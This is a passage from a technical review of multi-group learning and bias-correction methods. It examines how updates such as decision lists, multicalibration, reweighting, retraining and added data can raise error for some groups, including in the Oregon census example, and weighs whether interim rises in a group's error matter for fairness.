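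MGL-Tree used narrow models less often than Prepend, even in the Californian employment task, where both mostly relied on them. With logistic regression, it gave separate models to 26 of the 36 smallest groups. It kept the model trained on everyone for four of the six Native groups, whereas Prepend gave each of the six its own model.

The Californian data contain only 3,531 Native people. Under the theorem's margin, that is too few for any of these groups to get its own model, so the experiments must have used smaller margins. They show that the approach works well in practice, but the theorem does not explain their results.

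The group counts also make it much more likely that the headings printed in the 2022 bias-bounty paper are wrong. For New York employment, Deng and Hsu count 735 Native people, 11,089 people of some other race and 5,435 of two or more races. If the 2022 headings are moved by one place, that paper's counts are similar, at 829, 10,964 and 5,646.

A group's error can still rise before MGL-Tree visits it, when its parent group gets a new model. Suppose the tree splits people by age and then by race, and the figures in the worked example are training errors. Updating the model for young people raises the error for young Native people from 20 to 45 percent. MGL-Tree then visits that group and looks for a better model for it.

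Because the starting model belongs to the reference class, the group's best reference model has an error of at most 20 percent. That is at least 25 points below the inherited model's 45 percent, so it replaces the inherited model for the group if the margin is 25 points or less. If the margin is 30 points, the group's error could stay at 45 percent. As with Prepend, a group's final training error can exceed its starting error by at most ε(g). On new data, the theorem's bound is twice that.

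The tree also limits how often a group's error can rise. In a tree that splits by race, then sex, then age, the error of a group at the lowest level can rise only during the updates for its race and for its race and sex combined. After the group's own update, its error no longer rises.

This protection depends on which groups the tree leaves out. If the tree splits by race first, it keeps Native people as one group but divides young people among twelve smaller groups. The guarantee still covers young people indirectly, through the average of those groups' margins. But if the twelve groups are equally large, that average is about 3.5 times the margin young people would have as a single group. Deng and Hsu report similar results for every order of attributes they tried, although the order determines which groups get the tighter guarantee.

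### Learning for every group at once

Another approach is to train for all the listed groups together instead of correcting them one at a time. Tosh and Hsu do this by adapting a method for combining advice from "sleeping experts". Each expert is a group paired with a reference model, and it is awake only when the current person belongs to that group.

The algorithm goes through the training examples in turn. For each person, it combines the predictions of the experts that are awake, then adjusts their weights according to their losses. It saves the weights at every step. To predict for a new person, it picks one of the saved steps at random, picks an awake expert according to that step's weights, and uses that expert's prediction.

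With high probability, the resulting predictor is close to the best reference model on every listed group at once. The advantage over Prepend grows with the number of groups. For a tolerance of 10 points on a group with a weight of 0.025, and a 5 percent chance of failure, Tosh and Hsu's bounds require these amounts of data:

| Groups and models | Prepend, bound for short lists | Sleeping experts |
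|---|---|---|
| 11 groups, 12 models | 160 million | 490 million |
| 1,000 groups, 1,000 models | 36 billion | 1 billion |

The sleeping-experts method needs more data for the short list because its bound has larger constants. It is also harder to use. With 1,000 groups and 1,000 models, it tracks a million weights and saves a set of them for every training example. The same person can get different predictions at different times, and nobody can read the rule from top to bottom like a decision list.

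Okoroafor replaces the list of weights with a search for the best pair of group and model on weighted data. For n training examples, this takes n(n + 1) searches, or about 10 billion for 100,000 examples. A variant gives each person the same prediction every time. But unless P = NP, the joint search can be intractable even when searching over groups alone and over models alone is easy.

The problem is easier when each person belongs to only a few groups and the software can list them. Okoroafor's method for this case trains one model for each sufficiently large group, then combines the models with sleeping experts. If nobody belongs to more than k groups, the method needs at most 2k/ε training runs. In the New York data, where everyone belongs to three groups, that limit is 600 runs for ε = 0.01, but training one model for each of the eleven listed groups would take only eleven.

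**One-inclusion graphs.** *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) gets stronger guarantees by assuming that every group has a reference model that makes no mistakes on it. The method finds every set of answers for the training examples and the new person that fits this assumption. If only one set matches the known training answers, that set gives the prediction. If two sets match, they differ only in the new person's answer.

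The method treats each set of answers as a point in a graph and connects two points if they differ for exactly one person. It then solves a linear program, a type of optimisation problem, to decide which of the two differing answers to favour for each connected pair. The constraints limit the number of mistakes in each group, whichever set of answers is correct.

For any one group chosen without looking at the training sample, the expected group error is at most d/[μ(n + 1)], where d measures how flexible the reference models are on that group, μ is the group's weight, and n is the number of training examples. With d = 10, μ = 0.025 and n = 10,000, the limit is about 4 percent.

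A guarantee for all groups at once needs more data than a guarantee for one group chosen in advance. If there are many separate groups, the training sample has to include people from nearly all of them, and the last few can take many draws to appear. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) proves that in the worst case the required sample size grows at least in proportion to (1/ε) · log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for a single group.

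The graph can become very large, and the method must rebuild it for each new person. The assumption also fails for most census tasks, since two people with identical records can have different incomes. Bergam and colleagues extend the method to models that make mistakes, but the faster rates do not apply to this extension.

Training for every group at once avoids intermediate versions that could harm people, but a later retrained model can still be worse for some groups than the model it replaces. An organiser can limit this by adding the best earlier model for each listed group to the reference class before retraining. Each group's error can then exceed its lowest earlier level by at most the tolerance set for that group.

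### Groups that nobody has defined

For all these methods, someone must define a group, and the software must be able to recognise its members. Deng and Hsu note that privacy rules or other laws can make protected attributes such as race unavailable during training or use. Without that information, the software cannot measure a rise in the group's error or send its members to another model.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) tries to handle missing attributes by training a classifier to divide people into groups. It shows that this can do at least as well as using the true groups, but only if each learned group has the same distribution of features and outcomes as the true one. An organiser cannot check this condition without information about the true groups.

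Listing every possible group does not solve the problem either. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu, 2023) discusses a related task in which a model outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee that rate for every possible group and still give useful answers.

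The smallest possible groups consist of people with identical records. To avoid raising any group's error, an update must not raise the error of any of these. In a detailed survey, many such groups may have only one member in the data, and one person's result is not enough to tell whether the group's true error rose.

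## The same pattern in other correction methods

Besides using decision lists, developers can correct a model in steps by shifting predicted probabilities, giving some groups more weight in training, retraining the whole model or adding data. Each method can make the model worse for people the correction doesn't target. The result resembles the Oregon case only if overall error falls at the same time, because anyone monitoring the average would notice a rise.

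### Patches on overlapping groups

A model that predicts probabilities is calibrated if, among people it gives a 30 percent chance of an outcome, about 30 percent turn out to have it. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) requires this within every group on a list. Its algorithm looks for people in one group with similar predictions whose average outcome differs from their average prediction by more than a set tolerance. It shifts their predictions by the difference, then searches again.

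Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement: each group's average prediction only has to be close to its average outcome. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) use it in *Multiaccuracy* to correct models that someone else has already trained. A learning algorithm searches for groups whose predictions are too high or too low.

To see what one shift does, let S be the people it covers, μ their share of the population, f a person's predicted probability and y the outcome, either 0 or 1. Let δ be the average of y − f over S. Adding δ to every prediction in S changes the squared error there as follows:

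average of (y − f − δ)² = average of (y − f)² − 2δ · δ + δ² = average of (y − f)² − δ²

The squared error in S falls by δ², so the overall squared error falls by μδ². As with decision lists, the process has to end because the error cannot go below zero.

Now take another group U that shares some members with S, and let r be the average of y − f over those shared members before the shift. The same algebra gives

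change in U's squared error = Pr(S | U) · (δ² − 2δr)

An upward shift of δ raises U's squared error whenever r, the correction the shared members needed, is less than half of δ.

In the earlier population of 1,000, 300 people are young, 50 are Native, and 20 are both. Suppose the model predicts an average probability of high income of 0.30 for young people, but 40 percent of them have a high income. The algorithm adds 0.10 to all their predictions, and the overall squared error falls by 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. If the average prediction for young Native people was already correct, r is zero and the Native group's squared error rises by 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. If their average prediction was 0.30 but only 10 percent have a high income, r is −0.20 and the Native group's squared error rises by 0.02.

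A later shift might not undo this. Suppose the predictions for older Native people were also right on average. After the first of these two rises, the model overestimates the whole Native group by an average of 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm makes no further correction unless its list also contains young Native people as a separate group.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou prove a limit on such harm, which they call "do-no-harm". If the search can detect a group S and the group is large enough, its final classification error satisfies

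final error on S ≤ 3 · (starting error on S) + 4β

where β is a tolerance. The factor of 3 comes from checking two parts of the group separately, the people for whom the starting model predicted "no" and those for whom it predicted "yes". Suppose the starting model is wrong about a share e of the "no" part, so that a share e of those people are actually positive. Once the correction is finished, their average predicted probability is also about e. At most 2e of them can then have a probability above one half, since otherwise the average would be higher. The final model therefore makes at most 2e wrong "yes" predictions and at most e wrong "no" predictions. The same reasoning works for the "yes" part, and the tolerances add at most 4β.

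With β at 1 percent, a group that starts with an error of 2 percent can end with at most 10 percent. A group that starts at 26 percent, like the Native group in the earlier example, could end as high as 82 percent, so the limit is useful only for groups whose error is already low under the starting model. The limit also applies only to the final model, not to earlier versions, much like the multi-group guarantee.

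### Reweighting toward the worst-off group

Minimax training tries to make the highest group error as low as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, do this by repeating two steps:

1. Train a model that minimises a weighted average of the group errors.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its error), where η sets the size of the step, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

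Groups with higher errors gain weight, so their errors count more when the next model is trained. The final predictor uses a randomly chosen model from the set for each prediction.

In an invented example, group A makes up 80 percent of the population and group B 20 percent, and the learner can choose between two models.

| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 30% | 14% |
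| Second | 16% | 20% | 16.8% |

The weights start at the groups' population shares, so the learner picks the first model. With η = 5, one round raises B's weight from 0.20 to about 0.40. The first model's weighted error is now 18.1 percent and the second's is 17.6 percent, so the learner switches to the second. B's error falls by 10 percentage points, but A's rises by 6 and the overall error rises by 2.8.

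This pattern differs from the one in Oregon. When the weights equal the population shares, the first round minimises the overall error on the training data, so no later model from the same class can have a lower one. Helping group B increases group A's error, which raises the overall error.

Reweighting can lower overall error on new data if the training data were misleading. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that whether it does depends on which subgroups the method reweights. They trained 306 models on four image and text datasets, using four bias-mitigation methods. Group distributionally robust optimisation, one of the four, resembles minimax training but adjusts the weights while training a single model. Resampling, another of the four, gives every subgroup an equal share of each training batch.

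They built each dataset around a misleading clue. In the chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the clue was a pacemaker. The clue matched the diagnosis in 95 percent of training cases for one sex and 80 percent for the other, but in only half of the test cases. An ordinary model relied on the clue and was usually more accurate for one sex than the other, so reweighting by sex would seem the obvious response. The table averages the results of the two reweighting methods. "Group" means sex in the X-rays and an equivalent attribute in the other datasets.

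| Subgroups used for reweighting | Accuracy in the worse-off group | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Group | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random subgroups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Clue and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Clue, diagnosis and group | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Reweighting by sex did no better than reweighting random subgroups, because the clue is still misleading within each sex. Reweighting by clue and diagnosis gives more weight to cases where the two disagree, which also helps the worse-off sex. The losses in the second and third rows are smaller than the variation between training runs (about 2 points), but the gains in the last two rows are well above it.

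Across all four methods, using the group attribute alone worsened overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Alloula and colleagues report no effect in the "remaining 4", which leaves two experiments unaccounted for. They measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Some subgroup choices raised AUC by more than 7 points, while using the group attribute alone lowered it by as much as 14 points with one method. Results for the worse-off group largely followed the overall results, so a bad choice of subgroups usually harmed both.

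### Retraining the whole model

Retraining a model that uses the same parameters for everyone acts like an update that targets the whole population, so any group's error can rise.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, compared this kind of retraining with a targeted update. They trained a small neural network on census records from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it to Louisiana. In the Nebraska data, 19.9 percent of people had this coverage, compared with 40.4 percent in Louisiana, and accuracy fell by an average of 13.7 points.

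The SHIFT method tests whether a change of setting has harmed any sufficiently large subgroup by more than a chosen amount, then looks for variables that could explain the harm. In Louisiana, it found that accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half of the population. Demographic variables were a possible explanation.

Singh and colleagues then used 2,000 Louisiana records to update the model in different ways. One update retrained it for everyone with all the features. Another used demographic variables to correct the predictions only for members of the subgroup that SHIFT had found, and left everyone else with the original model, as a step in a decision list does. They tested the results on another 2,440 records and reported AUC on a scale of 0 to 100 with 95 percent intervals.

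| Model | Everyone | Subgroup harmed by the move to Louisiana | Subgroup harmed by full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

Full retraining improved the overall result by 3.8 points but left one subgroup with an AUC below 50, which is worse than random ranking. If that subgroup lies entirely outside the one SHIFT targeted, the targeted update did not change its members' predictions. The original model's AUC for them would then also be 66.4, and full retraining would have lowered it by almost 25 points.

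We cannot confirm the size of that drop because the figure for the original model is missing. The intervals for the two updates overlap, and their width suggests that the subgroup is small. A paired comparison of the two models on the same people could be more precise. Singh and colleagues found the subgroup by searching for harm, so new data might show a smaller loss.

Overall AUC compares positive and negative cases across subgroups as well as within them, so unlike an overall error rate, it is not a weighted average of the subgroup figures. It can rise while one subgroup's AUC falls, even if retraining improves every other subgroup only slightly. The experiment resembles the Oregon case but, for this reason, does not directly measure the same thing.

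Singh and colleagues also retrained the model for everyone using only the employment variables that a competing method had selected. Overall AUC was again 73.0. In the subgroup that this update harmed, AUC was 63.7, compared with 65.0 under the targeted update. This 1.3-point difference is weak evidence that targeting mattered there, because the intervals are more than 13 points wide.

### Adding data to help one subgroup

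Adding training data can have the same effect as retraining on new features, because the model must also fit the added cases. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with intensive-care records from twelve American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 more patients from either the same hospital or another one, and measured how accuracy changed overall and for each racial group.

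For hospital 458, adding data from any source made a logistic regression model more accurate overall and for White and Black patients, but accuracy fell in nearly every case for patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 420, overall accuracy and accuracy for White patients improved, while accuracy for Black patients and the "Other" group sometimes fell sharply. As in Oregon, overall error fell at both hospitals while a group's error rose.

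The affected groups are small. "Other" patients make up 5 percent of the records from hospital 458, so a test set of 400 would contain about 21 of them. Tan and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging results over five splits of the data, but they compared every addition with the same baseline. If the baseline model happened to do unusually well on those patients, every addition would appear to harm them.

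Tan and colleagues repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. The headings in the main results table are in the wrong order. They read Asian, Black, Hispanic, Other, White and Overall, but two later tables list the same numbers under different groups, as if "Overall" came first.

The later tables are almost certainly right, because only their labels make the overall change a weighted average of the group changes. For example, when emergency patients join the urgent-care training data, the group changes under the later labels average 0.5 points, which matches the overall change. Under the printed headings, they average about 1 point, but the overall change is −0.1. With the headings corrected, the changes in urgent-care accuracy, in percentage points, are as follows.

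| Data added | Overall | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective | +0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Emergency | +0.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Urgent | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

Tan and colleagues write that adding elective patients harmed Black and Hispanic patients. On the corrected reading, it harmed Black patients and, very slightly, Asian patients, but improved accuracy for Hispanic patients. In all three rows, overall accuracy rose while at least one group lost accuracy. But the urgent-care data contain only 12 Asian, 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients. One patient in a group of 17 changes that group's accuracy by about 6 points, so none of these small changes is good evidence of harm on its own.

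Using the larger hospital dataset, Tan and colleagues tested three obvious rules for choosing which data to add to help a particular group: add the source in which the group has the largest share, the source with the most members of the group, or the source whose members of the group are most similar to those in the test hospital. With logistic regression, none of these had a statistically significant relationship with the group's change in accuracy. With a neural network designed for sequences, all three did for Black patients, but not for other groups.

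A better predictor was the difference between the share of a group's members the model labels "yes" and the share whose true answer is "yes". A group's accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus this difference. If the model labels 30 percent of a group "yes" and the true share is 10 percent, at least 20 percent of the predictions must be wrong. Added data tended to help minority groups when it reduced this difference.

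Tan and colleagues also adjusted the finished models with a single calibration curve, fitted to 200 patients. The table shows the average change in accuracy after adding the least helpful source of data for each group.

| | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without calibration | −4.1 points | −3.4 points | −3.4 points |
| With calibration | −5.9 points | −13.0 points | +1.2 points |

They conclude that calibration improves the worst outcomes, but in these figures it does so only for White patients. One likely reason is that White patients are the majority in eleven of the twelve hospitals, so they have the most influence on a curve that applies to everyone. The figures for Black and "Other" patients vary by more than 4 points, but a 13-point fall is still large.

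### Bias mitigation and favourable outcomes

Many bias-mitigation methods aim to reduce the difference between groups instead of each group's own error. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether such methods help one group while harming another. They tested eight methods on predictions about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. Each task used one of four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, and they ran every combination twenty times.

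They measured three rates for each group in 32 tasks that compared groups by a single attribute, such as sex or race. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable prediction, such as "good credit". The true-positive rate is the same share among group members who qualify for that prediction, and the false-positive rate is the share among those who don't. Applying eight methods to each task gave 256 comparisons with the original models.

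| Rate | Privileged group: fell | Privileged group: rose | Unprivileged group: fell | Unprivileged group: rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 52.0% | 7.4% | 3.1% | 64.1% |
| True-positive | 50.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 55.5% |
| False-positive | 45.7% | 6.6% | 2.7% | 60.9% |

The table counts only statistically significant changes. Chen and colleagues call the result zero-sum because gains for one group usually came with losses for the other, but they use the term loosely, since the gains and losses need not be equal. Earlier studies of image and text models had instead found that mitigation made predictions worse for every group.

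Favourable outcomes are not the same as correct predictions, so these figures do not show whose error rose. If p is the share of a group that qualifies, the group's error is

p · (1 − true-positive rate) + (1 − p) · false-positive rate

When a group's true-positive and false-positive rates both rise, it has fewer wrong rejections but more wrong approvals. Equalised odds processing raised the unprivileged group's true-positive rate by an average of 2.5 points and its false-positive rate by 5.7. With those changes, the group's error would fall only if about 70 percent or more of its members qualified. Reweighting the training data lowered the privileged group's true-positive rate by an average of 5.8 points and its false-positive rate by 4.3. That group's error would fall if fewer than about 43 percent of its members qualified, even though fewer of them would get a favourable prediction. These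 thresholds are only illustrative, because the averages combine tasks in which different shares of the group qualified.

Chen and colleagues also tried applying the strongest method, MirrorFair, only to the unprivileged group. The privileged group kept its original predictions, so its results didn't change. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this made no significant difference to overall accuracy in 28 of the 32 tasks, raised it in two and lowered it in two. Because this comparison is between two uses of MirrorFair, it doesn't show whether either lowered overall error relative to the original model.

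As in a decision list, limiting a correction to one of two disjoint groups protects the other group, but not smaller groups within the corrected one. This protection can also disappear when the number of favourable outcomes is fixed. MirrorFair raised the overall selection rate by 2.3 points when applied to everyone and by 3.3 points when limited to the unprivileged group. A lender with a fixed number of loans could approve the extra applicants only by rejecting others.

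### Bias spillover in language models

Reducing one kind of bias can also increase another, an effect called bias spillover. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) cites a 2024 study of ordinary classifiers in which correcting unfairness for one attribute reduced fairness for another in 57.5 percent of scenarios on average. Two recent experiments tested for the same effect in language models. Both measured how models complete sentences or answer questions about social groups, not prediction error for people in those groups.

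Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four bias-reduction techniques on ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They targeted one type of bias at a time, either gender, race, religion or profession. Two techniques removed a "bias direction" from the model's internal activity, one edited the model's parameters, and one added instructions to the prompt.

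The researchers used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. The coherence score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the two meaningful continuations to the unrelated one. The stereotype score is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, with 50 as the ideal. A combined score brings the two together:

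combined score = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

Across 160 interventions, the combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6 percent of cases. The combined score for untargeted biases worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of evaluations. If Chand and colleagues used the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce significant worsening in only about 2.5 percent. On average, interventions against racial bias lowered the combined score by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession.

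The combined score can fall even when stereotyping decreases. Suppose a model has a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60, for a combined score of 72. If an intervention reduces the stereotype score to 55 but coherence falls to 78, the combined score drops to 70.2. Chand and colleagues also plotted stereotype scores separately and found many interventions that reduced the targeted stereotype while increasing others. The religion results are especially uncertain because they rest on only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves the coherence or stereotype score by more than a point.

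In this experiment, checking only the targeted bias would often have revealed the average harm. When the interventions targeted bias about professions, for example, the combined score for professions fell by 3.16 points. The interventions that succeeded on their target but increased another stereotype are closer to the Oregon case, although StereoSet has no equivalent of overall prediction error.

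Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, so their study comes closer to showing the same pattern. They trained three models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to prefer unbiased answers to questions about gender. They then tested them on BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, from age and religion to physical appearance. Half of the questions give enough information for a definite answer. The other half are ambiguous, and the correct answer is always that there isn't enough information to tell.

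Average accuracy across the attributes rose by 14.5 points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. When Paraschou and colleagues combined both kinds of question, accuracy rose for every attribute. On ambiguous questions alone, average accuracy rose by about 3 points for each model, but accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three. In Llama, it also fell for sexual orientation and disability.

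Part of the overall improvement came from Mistral learning the answer format. Before training, it often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed. After training, it gave valid replies to about 4 percentage points more of the ambiguous questions about physical appearance, but its accuracy on those questions still fell.

The result for physical appearance is also the most secure statistically. The ambiguous questions involve 30 tests, one for each of three models in each of ten categories, counting questions about transgender people separately. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0017. The falls for physical appearance meet this threshold, with p-values below 0.001, but the fall for disability does not, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. The fall for sexual orientation may or may not meet it, because the published range for its p-value,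 0.001 to 0.01, includes the threshold. Many BBQ questions are variations on the same template, so the answers are not fully independent and the true p-values are probably higher.

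## Whether interim rises matter for fairness

A group's error can rise partway through a correction process and fall again before the end. Whether this rise matters depends largely on who receives predictions from the versions in between. Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the Oregon experiment on survey records, and no one used the models to make decisions. The same rise in a model that a lender or hospital was already using could have harmed people.

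Globus-Harris and colleagues say their theory doesn't guarantee that a group's error will fall before the group is introduced, but they don't argue that interim rises are harmless. They call it "extremely undesirable" for a later update to undo an earlier correction, because someone had already identified the problem and fixed it. That reason doesn't apply to a group still waiting to be introduced, since nobody has corrected anything for it yet. But such a group can gain accuracy from other groups' updates and then lose it, and a wrong prediction does its members the same harm whether or not the group has been introduced.

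Their later definition of fairness gives a stronger reason to count these rises. In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris and colleagues consider a model fair if its error on each group is close to the lowest that any model could achieve. If f* is the best possible model for the available features, the unfairness to a group U is

L(f, U) − L(f*, U)

An update doesn't change f*, so a 10-point rise in U's error raises this difference by 10 points. By this definition, the new version is less fair to U than the old one, even if the organiser later replaces it. The definition includes no rule for weighing a temporary loss against a lasting gain.

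### Before release, in service and off the list

If an organisation makes all its corrections before anyone uses the model, interim rises harm nobody, and the multi-group guarantee depends only on the final model. However, the release can still raise a group's error if the finished model replaces one already in use. Suppose the old model has an error of 20 percent on a group, while training starts from a very simple model with an error of 40 percent and ends at 25 percent. The group's error falls by 15 percentage points during training, but the release raises it by 5.

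The 2022 procedure keeps its current model public, and Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that it could support a long-running programme to correct systems already in use. Each version would then affect people until the next one replaced it. A guarantee on the final model does little to help someone who was refused a loan under an earlier version.

Visible losses could also reduce support for the programme. In their study of bias mitigation, Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that even strong egalitarians may resist fairness policies if they believe one group's gain is another's loss.

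The final guarantee doesn't cover groups outside the searched collection, so an interim rise in such a group's error can become permanent. Suppose the collection includes Native people and women but not Native women. The starting model is wrong about 6 of 25 Native women and 7 of 25 Native men. After an update for Native people, it is wrong about 9 of the women and none of the men. The error for Native people falls from 26 to 18 percent, while the error for Native women rises from 24 to 36 percent. The final model could still meet the guarantee for both groups in the collection. This problem exists whether the corrections happen before or after release.

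Some problems go undetected even with a longer list. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct errors caused by data that misrepresent a group or lack the features that best predict its outcomes. A model can appear to improve for a group on the holdout set while getting worse for people the data don't represent.

### Whether a later correction makes up for the rise

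A later update can bring a group's error below its starting level. To see how much this makes up for an earlier rise, suppose each version in the running example is used for a month and makes one prediction about each of the 50 Native people. The starting model would make 13 mistakes a month. The updates for young and middle-aged people come first, and then an update for Native people lowers the number to 9.

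| Month | Latest update | Mistakes about Native people | Running total compared with keeping the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young people | 18 | +5 |
| 2 | Middle-aged people | 21 | +13 |
| 3 | Native people | 9 | +9 |
| 4 | None | 9 | +5 |
| 5 | None | 9 | +1 |
| 6 | None | 9 | −3 |

The Native group's error is below its starting level from month 3, but it takes until the end of month 6 for the group's total number of mistakes to be lower than it would have been without the correction. Even then, the people who benefit may not be the ones who were harmed. A correct prediction about one person in month 6 does not help another person whose application failed in month 2, unless the organisation reconsiders that application.

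A group is also not guaranteed a later correction. The Native group in Oregon got its own update, but four groups in one of the New York runs never did.

Another defence of interim rises is that the affected group often starts with high error, so it may still be better off than before the process began. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention high starting error only to explain why most waiting groups improved, not to excuse the exceptions. They give no figures showing whether the Native group in Oregon was still better off than at the start. A live model is also likely to start with much lower error than their single-split tree. If a group's error is already unusually high, that is a reason to take a further rise more seriously.

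### The cost of preventing rises

Preventing every rise in a group's error could deny improvements to many other people. In the running example, rejecting the update for young people would prevent 5 mistakes about young Native people but leave 28 mistakes about other young people uncorrected.

This is a good argument against a blanket veto, but the organiser can still protect the Native group by applying the update only outside the overlap. The conflict is harder to avoid if the software can't identify the group's members, or if the sample is too small to show whether the rise is real.

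An organiser could also avoid exposing people to interim versions by releasing updates in batches. The 2022 procedure already does this on a small scale, because it publishes a new model only after finishing the repairs that the latest update requires. On a larger scale, an organiser could collect a month's updates, compare the resulting model with the one in service on every listed group, and release it only if it passes. But people who would benefit from the first update would have to wait until the whole batch is released. In the example, a month's delay would lead to 28 avoidable mistakes among young people who aren't Native.

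### Which groups are left waiting

The acceptance threshold can indefinitely delay corrections for a small group. The Oregon experiment accepted any tree that lowered its target group's error on the holdout set. The formal procedure with ε = 0.01 would instead require an estimated gain of at least 0.0075. For a group with 552 of the 21,918 people, error would have to fall by about 30 percentage points to meet that threshold. If the Native group has only 372 members, as the corrected headings suggest, the required drop is 44 points.

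Participants could get around this by combining small groups. If ten separate groups each make up 0.5 percent of the population and can each improve by 20 points, each gain is 0.001, but the combined gain is 0.01, so the combined update would pass. However, the repairs would protect only the combined group, so one of the ten could lose accuracy if the others gained enough to offset it.

Someone also has to submit the update. Globus-Harris and colleagues hope that people from particular communities will contribute their knowledge, including people who are new to machine learning, but they acknowledge that the framework gives no guidance on how to find improvements. In the 2022 paper, they suggest an interface where people could mark bad predictions and the software would try to build the group and the better model for them. This would remove much of the technical work, but someone would still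 have to notice the errors, which is difficult for people who see only their own result.

Automated search could help groups that have no one to submit for them, as it did on average for Native people in the thirteen-state experiment. But the search looks for the largest reduction in overall error, so it also favours large gains over small ones.

The order of submissions then determines which groups see their error rise in the interim. In the running example, repairs can keep the Native group's error at 18 percent if its update comes first. If the young come first, the Native group's error is 36 percent until its own update arrives. Neither order reflects how much the groups need protection, which is an argument for registering both at the start.

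### The aim of harming no other group

The 2022 paper's stated aim is that correcting one problem should not harm any other group, but Theorem 14 covers only introduced groups. The abstract includes a similar claim, that there is "no tension" between the accuracies of different subgroups. This is true of the best possible model, but the Oregon case shows that it is not true of every update leading to it.

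In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris and colleagues state the claim more carefully, limiting it to the groups identified "so far". In doing so, they match the scope of the theorem but also concede that the original aim is unmet for everyone else.

The original aim is almost impossible to meet literally, because every combination of recorded features defines a group. A workable version would specify which groups to protect and how large a rise is acceptable. An organiser could then test whether an update meets that standard.

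### Levelling down

Some fairness methods reduce the gap between groups by making predictions worse for the group that was doing better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They are concerned with cases where one group's loss does not help another.

They give the example of a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can label more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the developers have done this as far as they reasonably can and a gap remains. A method that requires equal detection rates would then change some white patients from high risk to low risk. This closes the gap, but the system misses more cancers and no Black patient benefits.

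This happens because many methods try to equalise a rate while losing as little accuracy as possible. Changing the labels of the people the model is least certain about reduces accuracy only slightly, so the solution that loses the least accuracy is often to raise the rate in one group and lower it in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the tutorial code for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with deeper decision trees than the original. For all three fairness measures they tried, Fairlearn improved the rate for one sex and worsened it for the other. These results alone don't show whether one group's loss was necessary for the other's gain. To settle this, they propose methods for "levelling up" and show that these can improve results for disadvantaged groups without making others worse off.

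In the Oregon case, nobody made predictions worse for Native people in order to close a gap. The objection to unnecessary losses still applies, because keeping the old predictions for people in the overlap would have given the Native group, the target groups and the whole population lower error. However, the organiser would have had to check the overlap to know this.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare several views of what makes a distribution fair. In the running example, the update for young people lowers their error from 29.3 to 21.7 percent and raises the Native group's from 26 to 36. These views judge it differently:

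- A strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, would object because the gap grows from 3.3 points to 14.3.
- Someone who cares only about the worst-off group would object because the higher of the two error rates rises from 29.3 percent to 36.
- A sufficientarian, who wants everyone to reach an acceptable minimum, would object if the maximum acceptable error were 30 percent, but not if it were 40.
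- A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, could go either way. The young start with the higher error and gain the most, but the Native group ends up worse off than either group was before.

Someone who simply counts mistakes would accept the update because it removes 23, but should still prefer to apply it only outside the overlap.

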